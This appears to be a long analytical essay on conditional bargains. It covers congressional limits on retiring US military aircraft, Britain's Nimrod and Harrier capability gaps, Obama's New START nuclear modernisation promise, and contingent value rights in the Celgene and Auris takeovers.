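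GAO recommended that the Air Force document the costs and risks before asking again to retire the jets. It also recommended gathering better evidence on upgrading them instead, which the manufacturer had roughly estimated would cost at least $3.3 billion and take about 15 years. The Air Force rejected both recommendations, and GAO still lists them as open. However, the Air Force did not ask again to retire the jets in its fiscal 2027 request.

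### Laws that forbid retirement

Congress has written these limits in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) describes the rules for fighters.

| Type of limit | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The Air Force may not retire any F-22 | 30 September 2027 passes |
| Minimum fleet | The Air Force must keep 1,145 fighters assigned to combat | 1 October 2026 passes |
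| Instalments | The Air Force may retire no F-15Es in fiscal 2026, up to 21 in 2027 and up to 30 in 2028 | Each year releases its own share |
| Replacement | The Air Force may not retire E-3s if that leaves fewer than 16 | Enough E-7s arrive, or the service submits a plan |
| Certificate | The Navy may not retire a warship before the end of its expected life | The Navy Secretary certifies that the alternatives are not feasible |

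The E-3 provision comes closest to what a party giving up capability in a conditional trade would want. The compromise bill, as The War Zone quoted it shortly before Trump signed the act in December 2025, bars the Air Force from spending any fiscal 2026 money to retire an E-3, prepare to retire one, or move one into storage or the backup inventory if doing so would take the fleet below 16. The limit ends either when the Air Force has bought and received enough E-7s "to accomplish the required mission load" or 30 days after the Air Force Secretary sends Congress a plan for maintaining readiness and ensuring no lapse in capability.

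The clause about E-7s is strong because it keeps the old aircraft until the new ones arrive. If the E-7 is three years late, the E-3 stays for three more years, provided Congress renews the limit annually. The clause about a plan is much weaker because the Secretary writes the plan, and the quoted text does not require Congress to approve it. An optimistic plan could therefore free the Air Force from the limit before any E-7 is in service. Congress has some reason to doubt such documents after the F-22 episode, when the training report it had demanded by June 2023 arrived about ten months late.

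The Navy's rule requires more than a plan. The Secretary of the Navy must certify that it isn't feasible to keep the ship at reduced readiness, keep it with reduced capability, put it in the reserve or transfer it to the Coast Guard, and that the national defence strategy does not require the ship. The Secretary must also explain the reasoning and describe the options considered. GAO pointed to this rule as a possible complement to its proposals for aircraft. The Secretary still belongs to the service that wants to retire the ship, but a false certification would at least be on record.

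Minimum fleet sizes have a different weakness, because laws that prevent retirements can't produce aircraft. In May 2026 Meink told Congress that the Air Force had 1,098 fighters counting towards the minimum of 1,145. The missile strike on the E-3 in Saudi Arabia left the service with 15 by The War Zone's count, but that loss did not violate the E-3 limit either.

A fleet can also gain aircraft and lose fuel capacity. Between fiscal 2019 and 2025 the Air Force retired all 59 of its large KC-10 tankers and 21 KC-135s, and brought in 84 new KC-46s, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026). The fleet grew by four aircraft, but on GAO's figures its maximum fuel load fell by more than seven million pounds, because a KC-10 carried up to 356,000 pounds and a KC-46 carries about 212,000. Anyone writing a minimum into law has to decide whether the mission needs a number of aircraft, an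 amount of fuel, or a number of hours in the air.

### The case for retiring early

The services' strongest evidence is that aircraft availability has fallen as the fleet has aged. In 1994 the average Air Force aircraft was 17.2 years old, and 72.9 per cent of the fleet was available. By 2024 the average age was 31.7 years and availability was 53.9 per cent, the Congressional Research Service reports. A law that preserves the size of the fleet does not make more of it available, and may reduce availability further if old aircraft take parts and mechanics that could keep younger ones flying.

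The E-3 fits this pattern. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who opposed cancelling the E-7, described the E-3 fleet as barely operational. Yet the Air Force has to keep training people to fly it. Shephard Media's *New E-3 and T-38 awards expose US Air Force legacy fleet dependence* describes a contract worth nearly $30 million for E-3 crew training through August 2029. Those crews will need retraining when they move to the E-7.

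The F-22 ban gives a rough idea of what such a law can cost. The Air Force estimates that keeping the 32 jets costs about $360 million a year, or roughly $11 million each. The net cost is lower, since GAO found expenses that the estimate ignored, but it is still enough to matter to a new programme. The Air Force has a point when it complains that Congress asks it to modernise while forbidding the savings.

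Congress's long defence of the A-10, a 1970s jet, is harder to judge. The Air Force has tried to retire it since the 1990s because modern air defences would easily shoot it down, and the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) calls the latest restrictions micromanagement. But in the Iran war, A-10s held off enemy forces during the rescue of two American airmen, and the Air Force then decided to keep some of them until 2030. The jets were clearly useful, but that doesn't prove they were worth the money, because the Air Force might have spent it on something more useful in the same war.

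Early retirement does the least harm when other equipment can do the same work. The Air Force could retire its KC-10 tankers despite delays to Boeing's KC-46 because it still had more than 370 KC-135s, a type that entered service in 1957. The KC-46 has had faults in its refuelling boom and in the cameras that guide it, and GAO expects the decision on full-rate production to come about nine years late. As a result of the retirement, the KC-135s have flown more missions and needed more maintenance, and some may now have to fly until 2050 or even 2075. Without the KC-135s, the same delay would have left combat aircraft short of fuel.

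The Air Force can also arrange a fallback in advance. It plans to retire its eight E-11A communications aircraft in fiscal 2028 and has named a satellite terminal to fill in until a replacement arrives, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force To Retire BACN In 2028, Use Hybrid SATCOM Terminal*. The terminal may not be ready by then, but Congress can at least ask to see it working before the aircraft are retired.

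### Contracts that are expensive to cancel

A ban on retirement protects only the old capability, but the buyer can also protect the new one by signing a contract that costs money to cancel. American forces normally order one year's worth of aircraft or ships at a time. Under *multiyear procurement*, a single contract covers several years' production, usually up to five. Congress still provides the money annually. If Congress stops, the government owes the manufacturer a cancellation charge, up to a ceiling in the contract, for costs it had expected to recover over the whole production run.

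Suppose a manufacturer spends 100 on tools and bulk orders of parts, and recovers it by adding 20 to the price of each of five yearly batches of aircraft. Each batch costs the government 100, including the 20. After two years, the government still has 300 to pay, and the manufacturer still has 60 to recover. Cancelling would save the government 300, or 240 if it had to pay the unrecovered 60 as a cancellation charge. With the charge, the government will therefore keep buying if it values the remaining aircraft at 240 or more, rather than 300.

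So the charge works like a small version of the deposit in the earlier condition. It keeps a funder committed if its enthusiasm has faded a little, but not if it has turned against the aircraft. The manufacturer receives the charge, so an air force that has already scrapped its old fleet gets nothing from it.

Congress also generally allows multiyear contracts only when the design is stable and the services are confident of how many they need. Some members have proposed them for the F-35 and the F-15EX, which are already in production, but the American E-7 is still in development, and the Air Force has yet to tell Congress how many it wants. A new replacement is most likely to be delayed or dropped in its early years, before a multiyear contract is available.

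### Britain's ten-year gaps

British ministers can usually make these trades without a budget fight, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons controls both the plan and the money. In December 2009 the defence ministry decided to save money by retiring its submarine-hunting and maritime patrol aircraft, the Nimrod MR2, a year early. The MR2 stopped flying in March 2010. The ministry expected its successor, the Nimrod MRA4, in 2012, about nine years later than first planned. In October 2010 a new government cancelled the MRA4 in its defence review, and contractors broke up the aircraft.

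The programme had by then cost more than £3 billion. Dewatripont and Maskin's model suggests that a funder this far into a project will usually pay to finish it, because only the remaining cost matters to the decision. But the remaining cost of an aircraft includes flying it. The government had a large budget deficit to close, and it cancelled the MRA4 because it expected to save about £2 billion over ten years by not operating it. Britain did not choose another maritime patrol aircraft until 2015, when it ordered the American P-8 Poseidon. The first one reached Scotland in February 2020, by which time a planned gap of about two years had lasted ten.

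Under the same review, Britain withdrew the aircraft carrier HMS Ark Royal and the Harrier, the only British jet that could fly from a carrier. Britain had already ordered two larger carriers, and shipbuilders had started work on the first. In its 2011 report *Carrier Strike*, the National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, forecast that the country would have no carrier-borne jets until about 2020. Britain declared a first, limited capability with the new carriers and the F-35 around the end of 2020.

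The carriers survived the review partly because of their contracts. David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that cancelling the second ship would cost more than building it. His evidence was a letter from the shipbuilder, which had an interest in the answer, but the government did build both. The jets had no comparable contract, so Britain kept paying for ships while it had nothing to fly from them. The contracts also didn't protect the schedule. In 2008 the previous government had delayed both ships to save money in the short term, and the National Audit Office estimated that this added more than £1 billion to the final price.

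The review made a serious case for retiring the Harrier. Britain was fighting in Afghanistan and could not afford both of its older strike jets, so it kept the Tornado, which was available in larger numbers. When Britain joined the air campaign over Libya a few months later, Tornados flew from bases on land. But the decision became hard to reverse in 2011, when Britain sold its remaining Harriers to the United States for spare parts.

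The Royal Air Force kept some of its submarine-hunting skills through a scheme called Seedcorn, which posted a few dozen experienced maritime aircrew to squadrons in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some became instructors. Because they flew on their hosts' aircraft, they stayed current and learned newer equipment, including the Poseidon, at little cost to Britain. When Britain bought its own Poseidons, Seedcorn veterans helped to form and train the first crews. The Royal Navy similarly had pilots fly from American carriers to maintain their skills.

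Seedcorn shortened the recovery at the end of the gap by an unknown amount, but it could not fill the gap. When Britain suspected in late 2014 that a Russian submarine was operating off Scotland, it had to ask allies to send patrol aircraft.

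## New START and the promise to modernise the nuclear weapons complex

In April 2010 President Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, a treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017), each side had seven years to make its reductions, and the treaty would last ten. To win the Senate's consent, Obama promised to rebuild the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads.

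Approving New START required two-thirds of the senators voting, more than the Democrats had. Many Republicans worried about the weapons that would remain. One of them, Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, said in the Senate debate (*New START Treaty*, Congressional Record, 2010) that reductions without modernisation could leave the country with "a collection of wet matches". The United States stopped testing warheads with nuclear explosions in 1992, so it relies on scientists to inspect and refurbish them. Some of the buildings where those scientists worked dated from the 1940s. A smaller arsenal also has fewer spares.

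This was a conditional trade in the strict sense, but more than one party gave something up. Sceptical senators gave up their power to block the treaty as soon as they voted, and the armed forces gave up deployed weapons over the next seven years. As with aircraft, the funder's role was split between the president, who requests money, and Congress, which provides it. Russia had promised nothing about American laboratories, so if the money ran short, the United States could not keep its extra weapons without breaking or leaving the treaty.

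### What Obama promised

The promise began with a ten-year spending plan, known as the Section 1251 plan after the part of a defence law that required it. In May 2010 Obama proposed $80 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads. He then negotiated with Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who had pressed hardest for the money, and agreed to request another $4.1 billion over five years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By November the ten-year total was between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion, according to Medalia (2015), in *Energy and Water Development*.

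Two planned buildings became the test of the promise. The Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement (CMRR) would handle plutonium at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the Uranium Processing Facility (UPF) would replace ageing uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In its *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), the administration estimated that CMRR would cost $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion and UPF $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion, with the designs only about 45 per cent complete. At the high estimates, construction would finish in 2023 and 2024, although both buildings would be usable by 2020. Kyl complained that the earlier plan had set completion for 2020, so by his account the programme had slipped before the Senate voted.

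The administration said its spending figures were projections, not "fixed in stone", and that it would revise them every year. But it committed to "fully fund" the buildings.

On 20 December Obama wrote to Alexander, who had pledged with three other senior members of the Senate Appropriations Committee to support the spending. Obama called modernisation his commitment to Congress and said his administration would pursue "these programs and capabilities for as long as I am President". The letter mentioned the $85 billion but did not promise a sum for any future year. The Constitution required him to leave office by January 2017, more than three years before the plan ended.

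Obama added that if he limited spending outside defence, he would treat nuclear modernisation as defence. That protected the programme from cuts to civilian budgets, but not from cuts to defence. The four senators could not protect it from defence cuts, because the House of Representatives must also approve spending and none of its members had signed.

Kyl wanted something stronger, and his first draft of an amendment, in the Congressional Record's *SA 4892*, would have made failure to fund the plan "a basis for United States withdrawal" from the treaty. To seek agreement, he replaced that clause with a commitment to request several years of funding for the two buildings in advance. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), John Kerry, the Democrat managing the treaty, objected that a president can request money but can't guarantee that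 Congress will provide it.

The compromise required Obama to certify two intentions before the treaty took effect, which he did in the White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011). He intended to speed up design of the two buildings "to the extent possible" and to request full funding once the design work was complete. The funding request therefore depended on finishing the design, and Obama's own administration controlled when that happened.

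### What Condition 9 required

The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted against it. Alexander and Bob Corker, Tennessee's other Republican senator, voted in favour, and both had said how much the modernisation plan mattered to them.

The Senate's approval, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), attached conditions binding on the president. Condition 9, on funding, opened by declaring that the United States was committed to providing at least the sums in the ten-year plan. But this declaration was a "sense of the Senate", an opinion with no legal force.

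The binding part came next. If Congress provided less than the plan required, or if the work turned out to need more than the plan had estimated, the president had 60 days to send Congress a report. It had to cover:

- how he proposed to make up the shortfall;
- how much extra money the work needed, if any, and for which projects;
- how the shortfall affected the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons;
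- whether and why it was still in the national interest to stay in the treaty.

Condition 9 provided no remedy if funding fell short. A shortfall did not suspend the reductions, oblige anyone to provide more money or release the United States from the treaty. The president himself judged whether the treaty was still worthwhile, and he faced no penalty if his report was late. A president who requested less than the plan called for did not have to report until Congress passed a budget that fell short.

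### Planned and actual spending

The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. Six days later Hal Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a bill that would have given NNSA's weapons work $312.4 million less than Obama had requested for that year. According to *Fact Sheet* (Reif, 2013), a defence of Obama's record, Congress restored only some of that money. For fiscal 2012 Obama requested the full planned sum, and Congress provided $416 million less.

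In August 2011 the two parties agreed on the Budget Control Act, which limited both defence and civilian spending. Obama's next three requests were all below the plan. Automatic cuts under the act took about 8 per cent from the 2013 budget.

| Fiscal year | Planned in November 2010 ($bn) | Requested ($bn) | Provided ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.6 | about 7.0 |
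| 2014 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 2015 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 2016 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2017 | 8.9–9.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 2018 | 9.2–9.3 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 2019 | 9.4–9.6 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 2020 | 9.4–9.8 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

The sums provided for 2011 and 2012 come from Nuclear Watch NM's *FY2013 NNSA Budget Tabulation For Selected Items*. The 2013 figure is an estimate, made by taking 8 per cent off the $7.56 billion that NNSA would otherwise have had. The 2014 and 2015 figures are Medalia's. They slightly overstate the shortfall because they leave out some counterterrorism work that later moved to another account.

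From 2011 to 2015 Congress provided about $36.7 billion of a planned $39.6 billion, a shortfall of roughly 7 per cent. Spending then rose above the plan, and NNSA received about $89 billion over the full ten years, more than Obama had promised. The 2010 bargain does not explain all of this spending. Obama's request for 2016 returned to roughly the planned level, but the largest increases came under Donald Trump, who had his own plans for the arsenal and no obligation to the senators of 2010.

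Delays in funding can also do a good deal of harm that doesn't show in the total, even if the total eventually catches up. A construction project that loses funding in its early years may have to stop, and more money in 2019 can't make up for the lost time.

### The plutonium building

CMRR was hit hardest. Obama's request for fiscal 2013 contained no money to build it and delayed the work by at least five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *GOP Raps Obama on Nuclear Budget*. The same request more than doubled UPF's budget, to $340 million. Reif attributes the delay partly to the rising costs of UPF and of refurbishing the B61 bomb, which left less money for Los Alamos. A House subcommittee had already shown doubts about CMRR the year before, when it cut the project's funding by a third.

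The technical argument was about pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. At a hearing in March 2012, Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican who had not voted for the treaty, complained that the delay would leave NNSA unable to make the 50 to 80 pits a year that the Pentagon required. Thomas D'Agostino, NNSA's head, replied that the agency could use other buildings and save $1.3 billion over five years. A week later he told senators that the agency's existing capacity of about 10 to 20 pits a year was enough for the next decade. A National Academy of Sciences panel offered some support for a cheaper route, finding that an existing Los Alamos building could make at least 40 pits a year after relatively modest changes.

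Obama had promised in his certification to request full funding for CMRR once its design was complete. The design was still unfinished in the spring of 2012, and by deferring the project his administration also delayed the design's completion, so he never had to request the money under that promise.

Congress's cut to the 2012 budget had meanwhile triggered Condition 9, which required a report by the end of February 2012. Obama delegated the writing on 16 March, and his energy and defence secretaries, Steven Chu and Leon Panetta, sent the report on 5 June. It was a page and a half long, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Panetta and Chu* (2012). Chu and Panetta requested no extra money, reported no harm to the weapons so far and concluded that the United States should stay in the treaty. Their report met the requirements of Condition 9, three months late, but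 did not reduce the shortfall.

### The attempt to hold back the reductions

Some House Republicans wanted a stronger penalty. In March 2012 Michael Turner of Ohio and seven colleagues introduced H.R. 4178, which would have withheld money for reducing deployed weapons until Obama certified that modernisation had the funding set out in the Section 1251 plan. The bill resembled the laws that keep old aircraft in service until new ones arrive. The Pentagon planned to make most of its reductions towards the end of the seven years, which gave the sponsors more leverage.

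H.R. 4178 died in committee (LegiScan, *US HB4178*, 2012). Turner also had its text added to that year's House defence bill by a committee vote of 34 to 28, and the House passed the bill in May. The White House threatened a veto. The Senate Armed Services Committee declined to add a similar provision to its own bill, on the grounds that the link between modernisation and the treaty was already sufficiently established (Collina, *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*), and the reductions went ahead.

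Turner's threat was hard to carry out because doing so would have hurt the country more than the people who had cut the budget. If the United States had stopped its reductions, it would have risked Russia's reductions and its own right to inspect Russian bases, which American inspectors had used 18 times in the treaty's first year. Even Corker, who was angry about the money, did not call for the reductions to stop.

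Another provision in the House bill was better targeted. It would have barred spending on reductions in non-deployed warheads unless the president certified that CMRR would be built by 2021 and operating by 2024, according to the American Security Project. New START does not limit warheads in storage, so the United States could have kept them without breaching the treaty. Keeping them also made sense if the country could not make new pits, since technicians can reuse the pits from old warheads.

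### What happened by 2026

The United States met all three limits by the deadline in February 2018, when it had 1,350 deployed warheads on 652 missiles and bombers. It gave up less capability than it appeared to. In 2012 it had 1,040 launchers and bombers that counted towards the limit of 800, so it had to remove 240. But 150 of those were empty missile silos, test silos and stored bombers that the armed forces no longer kept ready for use. The Pentagon expected to spend $47 million to eliminate or convert them.

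The construction projects went much worse. The government cancelled CMRR's main plutonium building in 2014. Congress later required NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030. NNSA split the work between Los Alamos and a site in South Carolina, but has since said it will miss the deadline. It also redesigned UPF as several smaller buildings, hoping to finish by 2025 for no more than $6.5 billion. The estimate has since passed $10 billion, and the completion date has slipped to the early 2030s.

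Obama's successors kept the United States in New START, and in 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Over its 15 years the United States made every reduction the treaty required, but neither of the two buildings at the centre of the bargain opened.

NNSA kept old buildings running and finished refurbishing the Navy's W76 warheads by early 2019, avoiding the collapse that some senators had feared. Kyl had warned that without the new buildings the country would lose its capacity to maintain the stockpile by 2020. New production is weaker, and NNSA still cannot make anywhere near the number of pits that the Pentagon wanted in 2012.

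### Did Obama break his promise?

In January 2011 Kyl told the Senate that it must hold the president to his word (*New START Treaty*, Congressional Record, 2011). He wanted the $85 billion, faster design work and both buildings finished by 2020. By March 2012 the Senate Republican Policy Committee was accusing Obama of breaking his promise by "significantly underfunding nuclear modernization". Republicans argued that the plan had won over wavering senators, who could not now withdraw their votes.

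Obama's defenders replied that the plan contained projections, that both parties had since agreed to limit spending, and that House Republicans had made the first cuts. Reif argues that the right test is whether the weapons remained healthy, and that the existing plutonium buildings were good enough for the time being.

The yearly figures partly support each side. Obama requested the planned sums for 2011 and 2012, and Congress cut them. Over the next three years, his requests fell about $1.2 billion short of the plan, which was roughly two-fifths of the total shortfall to 2015. Congress and the automatic cuts account for the rest.

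The Republicans have the better argument on CMRR, because Obama promised to fund the building in full and did not. He had good reasons to change his mind, including a cheaper alternative and a budget law he had not foreseen. Calling a figure a projection explains why a building might cost more or less than planned, but not why the administration stopped planning to build it.

In June 2012 Corker threatened a penalty that he could impose by himself, saying he would be very reluctant to agree to any treaty with Obama's administration until it changed its position on funding. The administration was then seeking a vote on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and hoped to revive a treaty banning nuclear tests. The Senate has approved neither, but many Republicans had opposed both long before the dispute over Los Alamos, so it is hard to say how much the broken promise hurt Obama.

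## The Celgene payment that lapsed when approval came 36 days late

People who sell a company can usually go to court if the buyer breaks a promise to pay them more later, because the promise is in a contract. The senators who voted for New START had no such recourse when the modernisation money ran short. In an *earn-out*, the owners hand over the business now for part of the price, and the buyer owes more if the business later reaches agreed milestones. When a company has thousands of public shareholders, the buyer may instead give them a *contingent value right* (CVR) for each share, which entitles the holder to a payment if a stated event happens, usually by a stated date. A separate agreement sets out the milestones and appoints an agent to act for the holders, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Contingent Value Rights in Pharma Deals* explains.

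Both are conditional trades in the strict sense. The shareholders are the giver and the buyer is the funder. Such trades normally have no release condition, so the shareholders can't take their company back if the buyer misses a milestone.

These payments help when the two sides disagree about an unproven product. Suppose a drug will be worth 100 if regulators approve it and nothing otherwise. The seller puts the chance of approval at 80 per cent and wants at least 80, while the buyer puts it at 40 per cent and will pay at most 40, so no upfront price suits both. But both can accept a payment of 100 due only on approval, because it is worth 80 by the seller's estimate and costs 40 by the buyer's.

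Drug companies have used CVRs more often in recent years. *Contingent Value Rights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Gibson Dunn, found them in 19 of 116 takeovers of listed drug companies worth $1 billion to $25 billion between 2015 and mid-2026. Since 2023 they have appeared in roughly a quarter to a third of such deals each year.

### Three approvals or nothing

Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene, a rival drug company, for $80.3 billion in November 2019, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Faces Renewed, $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). Celgene's shareholders received one Bristol-Myers share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right (CVR) for each share they held. Under Bristol-Myers Squibb's *Contingent Value Rights Agreement* (2019), each CVR would pay $9, for a total of about $6.4 billion, if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three Celgene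 drugs on time.

| Drug | Disease | Deadline | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozanimod | Multiple sclerosis | 31 December 2020 | 25 March 2020 |
| Liso-cel, sold as Breyanzi | A type of lymphoma | 31 December 2020 | 5 February 2021 |
| Ide-cel, sold as Abecma | Multiple myeloma | 31 March 2021 | 26 March 2021 |

The agreement ended automatically on 1 January 2021 because liso-cel did not yet have approval. Holders got nothing for ozanimod, which had been approved nine months before its deadline, or for ide-cel, which was later approved five days before its own. If the agreement had promised $3 for each drug separately, holders would have received $6 per CVR with the same approval dates, or about $4.3 billion in total. Gibson Dunn reports that most CVR agreements do pay for each milestone separately.

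The shareholders had a better bargain in one respect than an air force whose ministry judges its own promises. An outside agency, the FDA, decided whether to approve each drug, and Bristol-Myers could not change the deadlines by itself. But the company still had a good deal of control over the pace, because it prepared the applications, answered the FDA's questions and was responsible for having factories ready for inspection.

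### What a short delay was worth

An all-or-nothing deadline gives the buyer a strong reason to be slightly late. If each month without the drug cost the buyer $50 million in lost profit (an invented figure), finishing 36 days late would cost about $60 million and save $6.4 billion. The deal covered three drugs, so a buyer that wanted to avoid the payment would need to delay only one, and could pick the one that cost it least to delay.

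The contract could instead have reduced the payment by a set amount for each month of delay. The table compares two such schedules with the actual terms, using the same invented loss of $50 million a month.

| Payment if the drug is late | Holder gets after 36 days | Buyer's net gain from 36 days' delay | From 6 months | From 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $6,340m | $6,100m | $5,200m |
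| $9 minus 37.5 cents a month | $8.55 | $260m | $1,300m | $5,200m |
| $9 minus 6 cents a month | $8.93 | −$9m | −$44m | −$176m |

A payment that falls by 37.5 cents a month reaches zero after two years. The buyer still gains from delay, since each month saves it $267 million and costs it only $50 million. But a delay of a few weeks gains it about 4 per cent of what it would under the all-or-nothing terms. To avoid the whole payment, it would have to delay the drug for two years, which is much harder to explain to the FDA, its investors and eventually a judge.

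The buyer stops gaining from delay only if each month of delay lowers the payment by less than it lowers the buyer's profit, as it does at 6 cents a month. But the buyer then pays nearly the full price for a drug that might arrive years late, so it will usually want a steeper reduction. The right rate is also hard to set because nobody knows how well an unapproved drug will sell.

A sliding payment helps even when nobody is at fault. If a pandemic delays an inspection by 36 days, the holder loses 45 cents on the steeper schedule instead of $9.

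### The promise of "diligent efforts"

Sellers know buyers have this incentive, so they usually ask for an *efforts clause*, in which the buyer promises to work towards the milestones. Bristol-Myers promised "diligent efforts", which the agreement defines as the effort and resources a company would normally use, in its reasonable business discretion, on a product of similar market potential at a similar stage. The company could consider safety, competing products, the likelihood of approval, profitability and other relevant factors. The definition does not make clear whether the $6.4 billion payment could count against a drug's profitability. If it could, Bristol-Myers would have had a legitimate business reason to go slowly.

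The CVRs lapsed, but the agreement preserved liability for any material breach before it ended, so the efforts clause still matters. Holders say Bristol-Myers committed such a breach. A complaint on the court-records site Docket Alarm accuses the company of applying for approval of liso-cel without basic information the FDA needed to assess its testing methods, and then of failing to prepare the factories. According to the complaint, these actions had no legitimate business purpose other than delay.

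Bristol-Myers denies wrongdoing, and the pandemic gives it a plausible defence. In May 2020 the FDA extended its review by three months, to mid-November, after the company sent more information. It postponed the decision again in November because travel restrictions had kept its inspectors from visiting a contractor's plant in Texas. The holders argue that a complete application would not have needed the extra months. An outsider can't tell from the dates alone who is right, and, as with the late missile in Britain, the company that missed the deadline holds most of the evidence about why.

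Even a well-written efforts clause may deter a buyer only weakly, because a court that finds a breach will normally award the holders roughly the money they would have received. In the example above, a buyer that ignored interest, legal costs and its reputation would gain from delay unless it thought a court was more than 99 per cent likely to make it pay. If the payment fell by 37.5 cents a month, the threshold would be about 81 per cent.

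Buyers sometimes settle these lawsuits. In 2019 Sanofi agreed to pay $315 million to end one in which holders of CVRs from its purchase of Genzyme accused it of going slowly on a drug. No court ruled on the accusation.

### Five years on who may sue

So far the Celgene litigation has been largely about who may bring the case. Under the agreement, only a trustee could sue over a breach of this kind, and the original trustee was Equiniti. In December 2020, with the deadline near, one of the largest CVR investors said publicly that Equiniti was affiliated with Bristol-Myers and campaigned to replace it with UMB Bank. Holders of a majority of the CVRs agreed.

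*UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, describes the problem with replacing the trustee. The agreement let a majority of "holders" change the trustee, but defined holders as the people named in an official register. Nearly all the CVRs were registered to Cede & Co., which holds securities on behalf of investors. The investors had signed the papers themselves instead of asking Cede to sign, and Equiniti told Bristol-Myers that none of them was a registered holder. Bristol-Myers suggested ways to check what the investors owned, and in January 2021 it announced UMB's appointment.

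UMB sued that June. A year later, Judge Jesse Furman refused to dismiss the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Must Face $6.4 Billion Suit Over Celgene CVRs* (2022) reported. Nearly two and a half years into the litigation, Bristol-Myers argued for the first time that UMB had never validly become trustee. By then UMB had submitted evidence that the investors had since obtained authorisation through the registered holder. Furman still dismissed the case in September 2024, holding that later authorisation could not cure the defect. He said a properly appointed trustee could file again.

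UMB filed a second suit in November 2024, alleging that the company was liable for $6.7 billion. In December 2025 Furman dismissed some of its claims but let others proceed, including breach of contract (Stempel, 2025, *Judge Rules Bristol Myers Must Face $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug*). He also allowed a claim that Bristol-Myers had acted in bad faith by removing the CVRs from the stock exchange (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit*). In May 2026 he refused to reconsider.

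On 13 August 2026 the appeal court revived the first suit as well. It held that any flaw in UMB's appointment affected the bank's authority to act for the trust, not the court's power to hear the case. Bristol-Myers had accepted UMB as trustee while knowing the relevant facts, so it could no longer object. The court sent the suit back to Furman, whose court was already hearing the second one.

That appeal ruling is the latest decision listed on *Holders of Contingent Value Rights*, the investor page of the trustee, UMB Bank. The page lists no trial or judgment. The courts have not decided whether Bristol-Myers made diligent efforts, and the holders have received nothing from the trustee's case.

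JND Legal Administration's *Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, LLP Announces Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a proposed $239 million settlement, separate from the lapsed payment, for people who bought Celgene's ordinary shares between April 2017 and April 2018, before Bristol-Myers agreed to buy the company. They allege that Celgene misled them about several drugs, including ozanimod. Celgene denies this.

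CVR investors have also brought their own suits over what Bristol-Myers told them. Cohen Milstein's *Corrected Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), on behalf of people who acquired CVRs before the first deadline, alleges that the merger documents contained false statements. In October 2024, Stempel reported that Furman had dismissed a federal suit and that state judges in New York and New Jersey had dismissed others. The holders were appealing the federal ruling.

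### How Johnson & Johnson lost over Auris

The efforts clause in another takeover did go to trial. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in 2019 and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones. Johnson & Johnson had to treat Auris's main robot like one of its own priority products. It also could not take the cost of the milestone payments into account, a restriction missing from Bristol-Myers's definition.

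After the purchase, Johnson & Johnson made the Auris robot compete with one it was already developing, then combined the two projects. In September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American corporate disputes, ruled that the company had broken its promise about the effort it would put into the Auris robot and had committed fraud while negotiating the deal. The court awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion.

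In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the findings on efforts and fraud but overturned the award for one milestone, worth about $300 million. That milestone required clearance through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale. The FDA later directed the robot to another procedure. The lower court held that Johnson & Johnson had an unwritten duty to pursue it, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Gibson Dunn reads the decision to mean that sellers who agree to a milestone naming one procedure accept the risk that the regulator will require a different one.

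On that reasoning, a court would be unlikely to add 36 days to a deadline that both sides had agreed to in writing. But New York law governs the Celgene agreement, so the Delaware ruling doesn't bind Furman. In its main contract claim, UMB seeks damages for a lack of effort before the deadline passed, so that claim doesn't require moving the deadline.

Three other Delaware cases show how much depends on the wording.

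| Buyer and company bought | What the buyer promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexion, Syntimmune | The efforts of a comparable company | The buyer lost and owed about $220 million with interest, because it had put merger savings ahead of the drug |
| Cephalon, Ception | Reasonable efforts, with "due regard to cost" | The buyer won, because it could weigh the cost of the milestone payments |
| Medtronic, Companion Medical | Only that it would not act mainly to avoid paying | The buyer won before trial |

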